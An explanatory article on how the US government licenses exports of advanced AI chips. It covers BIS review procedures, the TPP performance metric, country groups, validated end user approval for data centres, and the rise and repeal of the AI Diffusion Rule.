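# Trusted-recipient access to advanced AI computing: how governments approve buyers and which criteria are public

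## Controlled chips, licences and trusted recipients

Under trusted-recipient access to advanced AI computing, a government decides which companies and public bodies may buy or rent time on the processors that train and run powerful artificial intelligence. "Trusted recipient" is a descriptive label, not a legal term, for any named company or body that a government approves for such access, usually on conditions. The United States runs the most developed system of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

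The system is young and has changed direction more than once. Morrison Foerster's law-firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS has been widening its controls on advanced computing since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Between those dates, BIS eased its policy on some sales to China and opened a route for approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Because of an executive order, the newest US texts use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", but they refer to the same chips.

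### Why chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the usual argument for controlling hardware rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre and uses a lot of power. Sellers can withhold chips, which are physical objects, whereas code and model weights are far easier to copy. Computing power is also easy to count. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, so a government needs to reach only a few companies. These properties give governments some influence over which AI systems exist, when they appear and who has them.

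A seller cannot always keep a company from using a chip, because the company can rent time on one in someone else's data centre. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import, until the remote access rule of November 2026 required licences for large rentals.

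The official reasons for the controls are partly military. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS lists better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation among the things advanced models could support. BIS gives a different aim, maintaining American technological superiority, in its January 2026 rule on China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS cited US leadership in AI as its reason for making some sales to China easier, but the same reason could justify refusing them, so the aim alone does not settle whether a given sale is good or bad.

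### Exports, reexports and transfers

US law distinguishes exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Because a transfer doesn't require the chips to move, a data centre operator can need a licence simply to use them for a new purpose.

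Many advanced chips are made in Taiwan and reach buyers without passing through the United States. US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced computing, in section 734.9 of the BIS regulations, applies to a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to US rules. It also applies if the chip comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. This second condition is very broad because the most advanced chip factories depend on American tools. The rule once applied only to certain destinations and to companies headquartered in China or similar countries. It now applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope while rescinding the rest of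 the Diffusion Rule.

A chip can be subject to US export regulations without needing a licence. The seller has to work out whether the particular chip, buyer and use require one. Where the chip ships from can also matter, because the easier licensing policy that BIS adopted for China in January 2026 covers only exports from the United States. BIS still starts from refusal when the same chip is reexported to China from a third country.

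### Measuring a chip

Which chips count as advanced is a matter of arithmetic. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the full control-list entry for these chips, numbered 3A090, and defines the measure as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on a datasheet. Bit length is the size of the largest number going into the multiplication. Chips tend to run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels most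 of that out.

A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. That TPP puts it in the stricter category, 3A090.a.

Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the recent China policy, is well over that line. Nvidia's product page lists the main version's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. The datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023) marks that figure "With sparsity" in a footnote. Sparsity is a technique that skips multiplications by zero, which doubles the headline speed when the data have the right pattern. Under the regulation, BIS counts only the "dense" speed, without sparsity, which is half the published figure.

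| H200 operation | Published speed (trillions a second) | Dense speed | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (tensor cores) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 1,979, with sparsity | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 3,958, with sparsity | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

Where the results differ, the highest one counts, so the H200's TPP is 15,832, a little over three times the threshold. The January 2026 policy on China is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 qualifies because the sparsity rule uses the dense figure. The figure in Nvidia's marketing would give it a TPP of 31,664, which is above the limit.

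TPP alone would miss small, efficient chips that a buyer could install in large numbers, so the control-list entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is in the stricter category if its density reaches 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of advanced logic has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in that category. If the area were 400 square millimetres, the density would be 5 and the chip would be in a lower category, 3A090.b, which requires a licence for fewer destinations. TPP also does not measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, so the January policy caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

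BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that its licence requirement for companies headquartered in China and similar jurisdictions also covers computers and other products containing the controlled chips.

### Country groups and the headquarters test

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into lettered groups with numbered subdivisions. Group A gets the lightest treatment, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 for missile technology. D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A country can be in several groups at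 once. Chips in the stricter category need a licence for destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in one of two favoured subdivisions, A:5 or A:6. Since November 2026 they also need one for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, meaning that chips end up with someone the licence does not allow.

Country groups change with foreign policy. The White House lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, and BIS removed the country from D:5 in February 2026 (BIS, 2026). Moving to a more favourable group does not always give a country freer access to chips. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, which would ordinarily have ended the chip licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for everyone except approved recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United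 Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Whether a buyer needs a licence for advanced chips can depend on where it is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Without this headquarters test, a company in Beijing could avoid the licence requirement by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in a country where none applies. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS states that a licence is required for any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company operates elsewhere. The requirement has been in force since 17 November 2023. It applies to destinations outside the United States, so it does not cover a Chinese-owned firm's purchase of chips for use in Texas.

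BIS had to issue that guidance because its own rule changes had caused confusion. The Diffusion Rule had moved the test into a new worldwide licence requirement, and when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters asked whether the older test had lapsed too. The older test still applied. Wise, Leonard and Young, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026), advise exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers wherever those customers operate, which takes much more work than checking a delivery address.

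The test can also produce odd results. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS considers a Chinese company's application for H200s delivered to China with no presumption either way, but presumes that it will refuse if the same company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore.

### Forbidden parties and approved parties

Governments also keep two kinds of lists of names, with opposite defaults for anyone not listed. The best-known list of forbidden parties is the Entity List, which names companies and bodies that BIS considers a risk. In comments to BIS in October 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), the US chip industry's trade body, put it at more than 3,000 parties, with another 400 on a separate list of military end users. Such a list restricts only the parties it names, so it doesn't stop a newly founded front company from buying until officials find it.

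With a list of approved parties, nobody qualifies until the government adds their name, so the burden is on a new company to come forward and make its case. The UAE rule created a public list of this kind, supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the regulations. Approved lists also exist on the supply side. A contract manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the stricter category unless it can show otherwise, and one way to do so is with a statement of the chip's performance from a BIS-approved designer.

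According to the Federal Register text, being on the UAE list does not remove the separate licence requirements for dangerous uses and users, including those under the Entity List. An approved data centre still may not pass its chips to a forbidden party.

### Three forms of approval

A buyer subject to these controls can get permission in three ways. The most familiar is a licence for a particular transaction. The exporter usually applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies under a policy set in advance. A presumption of denial means they refuse unless there are exceptional reasons to approve. Case-by-case review means they weigh each application with no presumption for or against approval.

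Under standing approval, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examines the recipient company once, and sellers can then ship to it without a new licence each time. The UAE list and the older validated end user programme both work this way.

The third form is a class exemption. BIS describes a type of company, and any company that fits the description needs no licence and is not vetted individually. Under the November 2026 rule, chips bound for the five countries with a diversion risk need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets certain reporting requirements. An American company building a data centre in Malaysia fits this description, but to receive chips without a licence in Abu Dhabi, the same company or its parent must be named on the UAE list.

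Approval rules can be precise on one of three questions and vague on another: who qualifies, on what conditions, and who can check the decision. The January 2026 policy specifies the chips exactly and the conditions in detail. Some conditions have nothing to do with whether the buyer is trustworthy, such as the one limiting total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. BIS and the reviewing agencies use their own judgement to decide which Chinese companies get a licence, and outsiders have little to check that judgement against because BIS publishes no running list of the licences it grants. The names on the UAE list are public, but the standard for adding one is loose. BIS weighs each request against American security and diplomatic interests, and considers whether the applicant can follow the rules and has followed them in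 the past. A rejected company could not tell from that standard how close it had come to approval. The exemption for US companies leaves officials the least discretion because it depends on corporate ownership. The seller first decides whether a buyer qualifies, and BIS has to rely on the seller's reports to check that decision.

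## How a licence application is decided

The seller usually applies for a chip licence, although much of the review concerns the buyer. Suppose a US company wants to ship 10,000 H200 chips to a cloud provider in China. It files electronically with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the purchaser, the recipient and the end user, and stating the quantity, value and intended use. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations on processing applications, limits a licence to the items, uses and parties described in the application and its accompanying letters. If the seller made a false statement or hid an important fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it.

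### Referral to other departments

Once BIS enters the application in its electronic system, it has nine days to check that the seller has classified the chips correctly, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or send it to other departments.

The departments of State, Defense and Energy have the right to review any application, though each can tell BIS which types it doesn't need to see. Defense deals mainly with controls for national security and regional stability, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. State has the widest remit, from missile technology to sanctions. The regulation still gives review rights to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999.

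A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. If it makes no recommendation in that time, BIS can treat it as having no objection.

### When departments disagree

President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), set up the present system for settling disputes. A disputed application goes first to the Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce Department civil servant, considers the departments' recommendations and normally decides alone. The applicant can give the committee information in person at an open session.

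A department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at assistant-secretary level vote. From there it can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the heads of the departments vote, and finally to the president. Only departments can take a case up this ladder. A refused company has a separate right of appeal. Each step has its own deadline:

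| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments send recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

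The steps add up to 90 days, the government's deadline to resolve an application or refer it to the president.

Departments escalate few applications. In the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (October 2021), Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, wrote that departments had traditionally escalated about 1% of applications to it, and then 5% to 10% of its decisions to the next level. At those rates, between five and ten in every 10,000 applications reached the level above the committee. The figures predate the chip controls of October 2022, and Kim expected more complicated rules to increase escalations, so the share for chips may well be higher.

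The voting rules give the Operating Committee's chair more influence than the position's rank suggests. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each have a vote on the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and if they split two against two, the chair's decision stands. For example, if the chair approves the H200 sale, and Commerce and Energy vote for it while Defense and State vote against it, the seller gets its licence unless Defense or State appeals to the Review Board.

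Some members of Congress have thought this arrangement too favourable to Commerce. In 2021 the House considered an amendment, which failed, that Kim said would have let any one agency dominate and rested on the mistaken belief that officials routinely ignored Defense. Defending decisions Kim had made as chair, Kim said that the vast majority of recent ones had followed unanimous recommendations, and that the others went against Defense because its case lacked facts or a legal basis.

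### Approval, return or denial

BIS can approve an application as it stands or attach conditions. It may propose the conditions during the review and ask the applicant to accept them. The seller must then tell the other parties on the licence which conditions apply to them. BIS can also revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice.

BIS returns an application without action if it lacks something crucial and BIS cannot get the omission corrected. BIS sends a notice explaining what is missing and how to fix it. It treats a resubmitted application as new and starts the 90 days again, so a return can delay the seller a lot, even though it is not a judgement on the buyer. BIS also returns applications for goods that turn out not to need a licence.

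Before denying a licence, BIS sends the applicant a notice of its intent to deny. The notice gives the legal basis, any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final unless BIS reports a change of mind by the 45th day after the date of the notice.

BIS must also give the specific considerations behind its decision in the notice, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. It can therefore cite the same concerns to refuse a licence and to withhold the explanation. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, companies generally learned the outcome of an escalated case but not which department had objected or why.

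### How long decisions take

A decision can take much longer than 90 days because some delays don't count towards that limit. The count pauses while officials wait for the applicant to supply information or agree to changes. It also pauses during a pre-licence check, in which US officials try to confirm who the buyer is and whether it is reliable. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision. Time also doesn't count while the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government about how the buyer will use the goods, or while officials consult other governments as an agreement requires. The executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a seller cannot use it to force an overdue decision.

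There is little public evidence on how long applicants wait, and little of it is specific to chips. By February 2025, BIS had put applications on hold and built up a backlog, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The agency hoped processing would return to normal as political appointees took office.

Companies were still complaining about delays eighteen months later. Imran Khalid's opinion article *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) discusses an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business with China. The council asked its members about licences for goods of all kinds. Many companies reported long delays, and 82% of them said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already fill the order. These companies have a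 reason to stress the harm from delays because they want to make the sales, and the finding may not apply to the most advanced chips, which are harder to replace. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in June 2026 senators from both parties proposed changes to how BIS administers licences, including new technical advisory committees.

Approval rates for chips are just as hard to establish. House committee records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Calculating an approval rate would also require the number of applications BIS refused, returned or left pending.

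### What a review policy tells an applicant

Before filing, a seller can look up the review policy for its chips and destination. A presumption of denial is a fairly clear warning that the licence may be refused. It also makes it easier for a department to object, because it can cite the presumption as its regulatory basis. Under case-by-case review, the department has to show what is wrong with the particular sale.

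Knowing that an application will be reviewed case by case does little to help a seller predict the result. The H200 seller can check its chips against the technical limits that BIS published in January 2026 and work out whether it can meet the conditions. But the policy does not specify, for example, how much a buyer's past dealings with the Chinese military would count, or how strong the evidence of those dealings would need to be.

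Past decisions would help fill that gap if companies could read them. Kim wrote that some escalated cases set precedents while officials treated others as one-offs, but the discussions stayed inside the government. The problem was especially bad after the United States extended licence requirements to lower-level technology for two Chinese companies, Huawei in 2019 and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation in 2020. The new rules did not make clear what officials should approve, so departments disagreed about what the policy was, and a "massive number" of cases reached the committees. Even with six years' experience as chair, Kim found many outcomes very difficult to predict.

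### The factors in the law

Several legal texts name things that officials should consider:

- ECRA's statement of policy lists the purposes of export controls. They include keeping goods out of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and threatening military programmes, preserving American military superiority, and strengthening the US defence industry. Others are carrying out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights, and meeting international commitments. The government must also consider the effect of controls on the US economy.
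- For individual licences, ECRA requires officials to assess the effect of a proposed export on the US defence industrial base, and to refuse a licence if the harm would be significant.
- The EAR's Part 750 tells BIS to consider the item, its end use, the reliability of the parties and available intelligence.
- Executive Order 12981 tells the Export Administration Review Board to consider foreign policy, national security, the domestic economy and the spread of weapons.

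None of these texts ranks the factors or defines how much risk is too much. ECRA also calls for departments to advise the president on "specific threats to the national security and foreign policy", according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, but even a specific threat can be hard to weigh against a commercial benefit.

Defense, Commerce and State could judge the H200 application differently while all applying the factors in the law. Defense could oppose the sale because the chips might help the Chinese military train better models. Commerce could reply that if the buyer can get a good substitute elsewhere, refusal costs an American company money without depriving China of anything. Kim described this argument as part of Commerce's role and called economic security part of national security. State might care most about the effect on relations with Beijing.

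The broad terms are less of a problem in obvious cases. When a sale would clearly help a weapons programme, Kim wrote, Commerce votes with the other departments to refuse it, whatever the economic cost. In other cases, departments define national security according to their missions, the facts and, to some extent, the political climate. Sales of advanced AI chips are often less clear-cut because an online shop and an army can use the same chip.

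Congress chose to give officials broad discretion. It has delegated its constitutional power over foreign commerce to the executive branch through several broadly worded statutes, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*.

### Decisions from outside the procedure

Under the executive order, a department can appeal to the president only after losing at every other level. For H200 sales to China, however, President Trump acted first, announcing on social media on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers there, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS published the matching review policy more than five weeks later.

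EconoTimes reports that the approvals in the House committee's records begin in that same December. If any of the December licences were for H200s, BIS granted them while its published policy was still a presumption of denial. That would have been lawful, since a presumption allows exceptions, but a company relying only on the regulations would have underestimated its chances of approval.

BIS issued the remote access rule of November 2026, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen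 a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The press release gives the government's reasons for wanting the rule but not the reasons other bodies wrote it. Shortly before it came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing the rule. The two accounts may be compatible, because Commerce could have been preparing the other bodies' draft for publication.

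The rule also appeared during a dispute between Commerce and Treasury over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a White House meeting over Commerce's failure to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to unnamed sources in *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). A Commerce spokesperson denied that the conversation took place. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Bessent said of the case on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". The press release crediting his department with writing a Commerce rule came out two days later. Commerce may have wanted to share the credit or to avoid responsibility for the text, but neither department has publicly given a reason.

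The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that industry had not expected some of the rule's provisions, and called its statements about the legal status of data centres already serving Chinese companies "contestable". An operator that wants those points clarified must ask BIS, which says it did not write them. Operators also apply to BIS for the licences the rule requires. If the reviewing departments disagree about a licence, the dispute goes to the committees under the 1995 order, on which the Treasury has no vote.

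## Standing approval for data centre operators

A large data centre receives its chips in many shipments, sometimes over several years. If every order needs its own licence, one late decision can leave a finished building empty. A standing approval avoids this, and in return the operator usually accepts inspections, regular reports and limits on who may use the machines.

### Supercomputers and the first validated end users

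Governments attached conditions like these to computers long before AI chips existed. In the 1980s and 1990s, American officials worried that a buyer would use a supercomputer sold for civil research to design nuclear weapons or missiles. The best-known case is India's purchase of a Cray to forecast the monsoon. India wanted the two-processor X-MP/24, but in 1987 the Reagan administration agreed to sell it the less powerful X-MP/14, with restrictions on who could use it and for what.

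Those safeguards suited a single machine in one room with a short list of users. A cloud data centre may have thousands of customers who never enter the building, so restricting entry does much less to control what they do with the chips.

BIS set up the validated end user (VEU) programme in 2007 to cover repeat shipments to trusted companies in China and India. Each approval is limited to specific goods and sites. For example, a Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, has been on the list since October 2007. Its entry gives the control-list numbers of the goods it may receive and the street addresses of the depots that may receive them. Approval in one country does not carry over to another. Recipients in China may use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military purposes.

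BIS can remove entities from the list. It removed three in China in December 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), and later withdrew the status of the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix.

### What a data centre had to show

BIS opened the programme to data centres on 2 October 2024. The new authorisation covered every destination where advanced chips needed a licence, except the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. This excluded China, which remained eligible under the older programme. An approved operator could receive almost anything on the US control list that a data centre needs, apart from most military items and goods controlled for missile technology or crime control.

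The operator could apply for itself, whereas the seller usually applies for an ordinary licence. VEU applicants already had to describe their structure and ownership. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) also required data centre operators to submit:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or some similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it
- an account of any business or corporate ties to parties on the Entity List, the military end-user list or US sanctions lists
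- a description of the security at each site, including which employees could enter it or log in to its systems
- an information security plan covering monitoring, staff and incidents and, for a cloud provider, how it managed its customers' identities and access
- an estimate of how much computing power each intended use required
- a description of the network and the companies providing services to it
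- a plan for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain
- an outline of its export control training and compliance procedures.

Officials could check some of these items against each other. If an operator listed a few regional banks as its customers but wanted 50,000 H200s, it would have to explain why in its estimate of computing power. The list of potential customers was probably weaker evidence, since an operator still building its data centre may not know who will rent from it.

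Some of BIS's criteria were beyond the applicant's control. Officials would consider whether the host country had assured the US government that the technology would be used safely and securely. They could also consider the country's export controls and its adherence to international control regimes. BIS told interested companies that their national government would need to approach the Commerce and State departments. A well-run operator could therefore fail because its government was slow or unwilling to negotiate. The wording is also hard to apply to an operator based in one country and building in another, because BIS refers to the host country in one sentence and the company's national government in the next.

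### Who decided, and on what basis

The End-User Review Committee made the decision. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies as appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the committee weighs national security factors such as the level of technology, the end customers and the applicant's compliance plans.

The committee's procedures require a unanimous vote to add a company to the list but only a majority to remove one. Any department on the committee can therefore block a data centre's VEU status, and Commerce would then have to take the dispute to a higher level. Departments have less power over ordinary licences. If Defense opposes a single H200 shipment, the Operating Committee's chair can approve it anyway and leave Defense to appeal. Requiring unanimity for VEU status makes some sense, because a standing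 approval covers shipments that no department will review individually.

BIS published the factors the committee would consider. Besides the host country's record, they included the applicant's history of appropriate use, its compliance with US export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion, its plans for future technology, and its relationships with US and foreign companies. But the regulation introduces these factors with "including but not limited to" and gives no weights or pass marks, so approval was largely a matter of judgement. An operator could tell what a complete application had to contain, and that a Chinese investor or customer might matter, but not how large a stake or contract would be disqualifying.

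A refusal did little legal harm, since it created no new licence requirement and did not bar the company from receiving chips under individual licences. The main drawbacks of applying were the work and the need to disclose customer lists and security plans to a foreign government.

### Conditions and reports

BIS would send each successful applicant a letter setting out the goods it could receive and conditions tailored to the risks. The operator might have to bar anyone working for a party on the Entity List, for example, or agree not to supply computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to companies or countries of concern. BIS gave no figure for those thresholds in the rule. The public list includes each approved company, its eligible goods and its sites, but not its conditions.

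Before the first shipment, the exporter had to get the operator to certify how it would use the goods and comply with the programme. The operator then had to report to BIS every January and July on its inventory, the arrival date and recipient of each delivery, and how it and each of its customers were using its computing power. US officials could inspect records on site. The operator could move chips between its own approved locations within a country, but not pass them to another company there.

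Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* notes that these entry requirements were stricter than those of the general programme. It quotes Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, promising to "rigorously vet applicants". BIS expected the rule to lead to only ten applications, which suggests it had a few large operators in mind.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

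In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and made standing approval central to the new system. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau said the updated authorisation would make it easier to export to destinations that did not raise national security concerns.

People commonly described the rule as dividing countries into three tiers. The top tier included the United States and 18 allies and partners, by the count of the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could generally receive chips there without a licence. The bottom tier included Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Every other country was in the middle tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top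 tier. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, along with Malaysia and Brazil.

For buyers in the middle tier, BIS would presume approval until the country reached its quota, and after that it would review applications under a policy of denial. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the quota as a cumulative TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H200s a country could receive was

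790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900.

Suppose a middle-tier country had already received 40,000 H200s, totalling about 633 million TPP. It would have about 157 million TPP of its quota left, enough for another 9,900. The presumption of approval would cover a new order for 8,000 chips, but an order for 15,000 would exceed the quota. Its government could as much as double the limit, to about 99,800 H200s, by giving the United States national security assurances. Because BIS set the quota in computing power, a country switching to chips twice as powerful could buy only half as many.

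The quota operated through licence reviews, which companies could avoid by using an exception for small quantities or by becoming a validated end user. There were now two kinds of validated end user.

A universal VEU had to be headquartered in a top-tier country. A single authorisation let it build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. BIS would publish the addresses of the VEU's authorised data centres. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, the operator needed its own universal authorisation.

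Universal VEUs had no fixed quota of chips. Instead, BIS limited how they could spread their total AI computing power, counting that of parents and subsidiaries. For an American company with the equivalent of a million H200s, the limits would have been:

| Location | Maximum share | Maximum number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the top tier | 25% | 250,000 |
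| Any one country outside the top tier | 7% | 70,000 |

The company would have had to keep at least 500,000 chips at home. To use its full allowance for countries outside the top tier, it would have needed sites in at least four of them. A universal VEU from another top-tier country, such as France, faced the 25% and 7% limits but did not have to keep half its computing power at home.

These percentages favoured the largest companies. The American company in the table could have put 70,000 H200s in Malaysia, while Malaysia's basic quota allowed 49,900 for all the buyers there who needed licences. A company with 100,000 chips in total could have put only 7,000 there. To add more, it would have had to expand elsewhere too.

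A national VEU could be headquartered anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but its approval applied to specific countries. A Malaysian operator, for example, could have used this route to build in Malaysia. It would have had its own limit for each country, which the White House described as the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. That is more than six times the basic country quota, so how much an ambitious operator in the middle tier could build would have depended mostly on whether the committee approved it.

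BIS set exact limits on how much an operator could install and where, so a company could work out whether a planned site would break the 7% limit. BIS also published baseline security obligations, some of which would have applied only from January 2026. But getting VEU status still depended on the committee's judgement, and a government hoping to double its country's quota could not know in advance which assurances would be enough.

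The rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have required a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial for companies headquartered outside the top tier. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best of these open models. Without this part of the rule, a company in a country with few chips could have had a model trained elsewhere and then imported the weights.

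### The dispute over quotas

Nvidia objected to the rule in January 2025, arguing that BIS was trying to control technology already common in gaming computers and that this would not improve American security. The European Commission complained that the rule restricted some EU members and not others, and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. The Trump administration's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, citing the burden on companies and the diplomatic damage from giving dozens of countries second-tier status.

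Some critics accepted vetting but opposed quotas. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted BIS to keep the security standards and remove the limits on quantity. If an operator can show that its chips are secure, a cutoff at 50,000 chips seems hard to justify.

The rule's defenders answered that security checks address the danger that a particular operator will leak or misuse its chips, while quotas and geographic shares address where computing power builds up overall. A government might trust every data centre in a country and still not want a large part of the world's AI training to happen there, because a later government there could seize the chips or change sides. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one of BIS's aims was to have the largest training clusters built where the risk of diversion or misuse was relatively low.

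The two sides also disagreed about what refused buyers would do. Critics warned that countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, and Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, asserts that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with hardware companies outside the United States. Gayed was writing for an investment newsletter that presented Nvidia as a stock idea. Negotiations also do not show that a company could supply the hardware, and defenders doubted that China could make enough advanced chips to replace American ones. The answer depends on how many such chips China can make, which changes from year to year, so a quota that was safe in 2025 might have driven customers away by 2027.

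Smuggling was the defenders' other main concern. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule in April 2025 but wanted BIS to tighten the exception for small orders because smugglers could exploit it. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia sells chips, so each had a commercial interest in its position.

Later events gave both sides some support. The five countries that the Trump administration identified as diversion risks in November 2026 had all been in the middle tier, so both administrations worried about chips leaking through third countries. But the Trump administration named only five countries, and not Poland or Portugal, whereas the Biden administration had put more than a hundred under quotas.

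### What remains

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The text, including detailed instructions for becoming a universal VEU, stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury says companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

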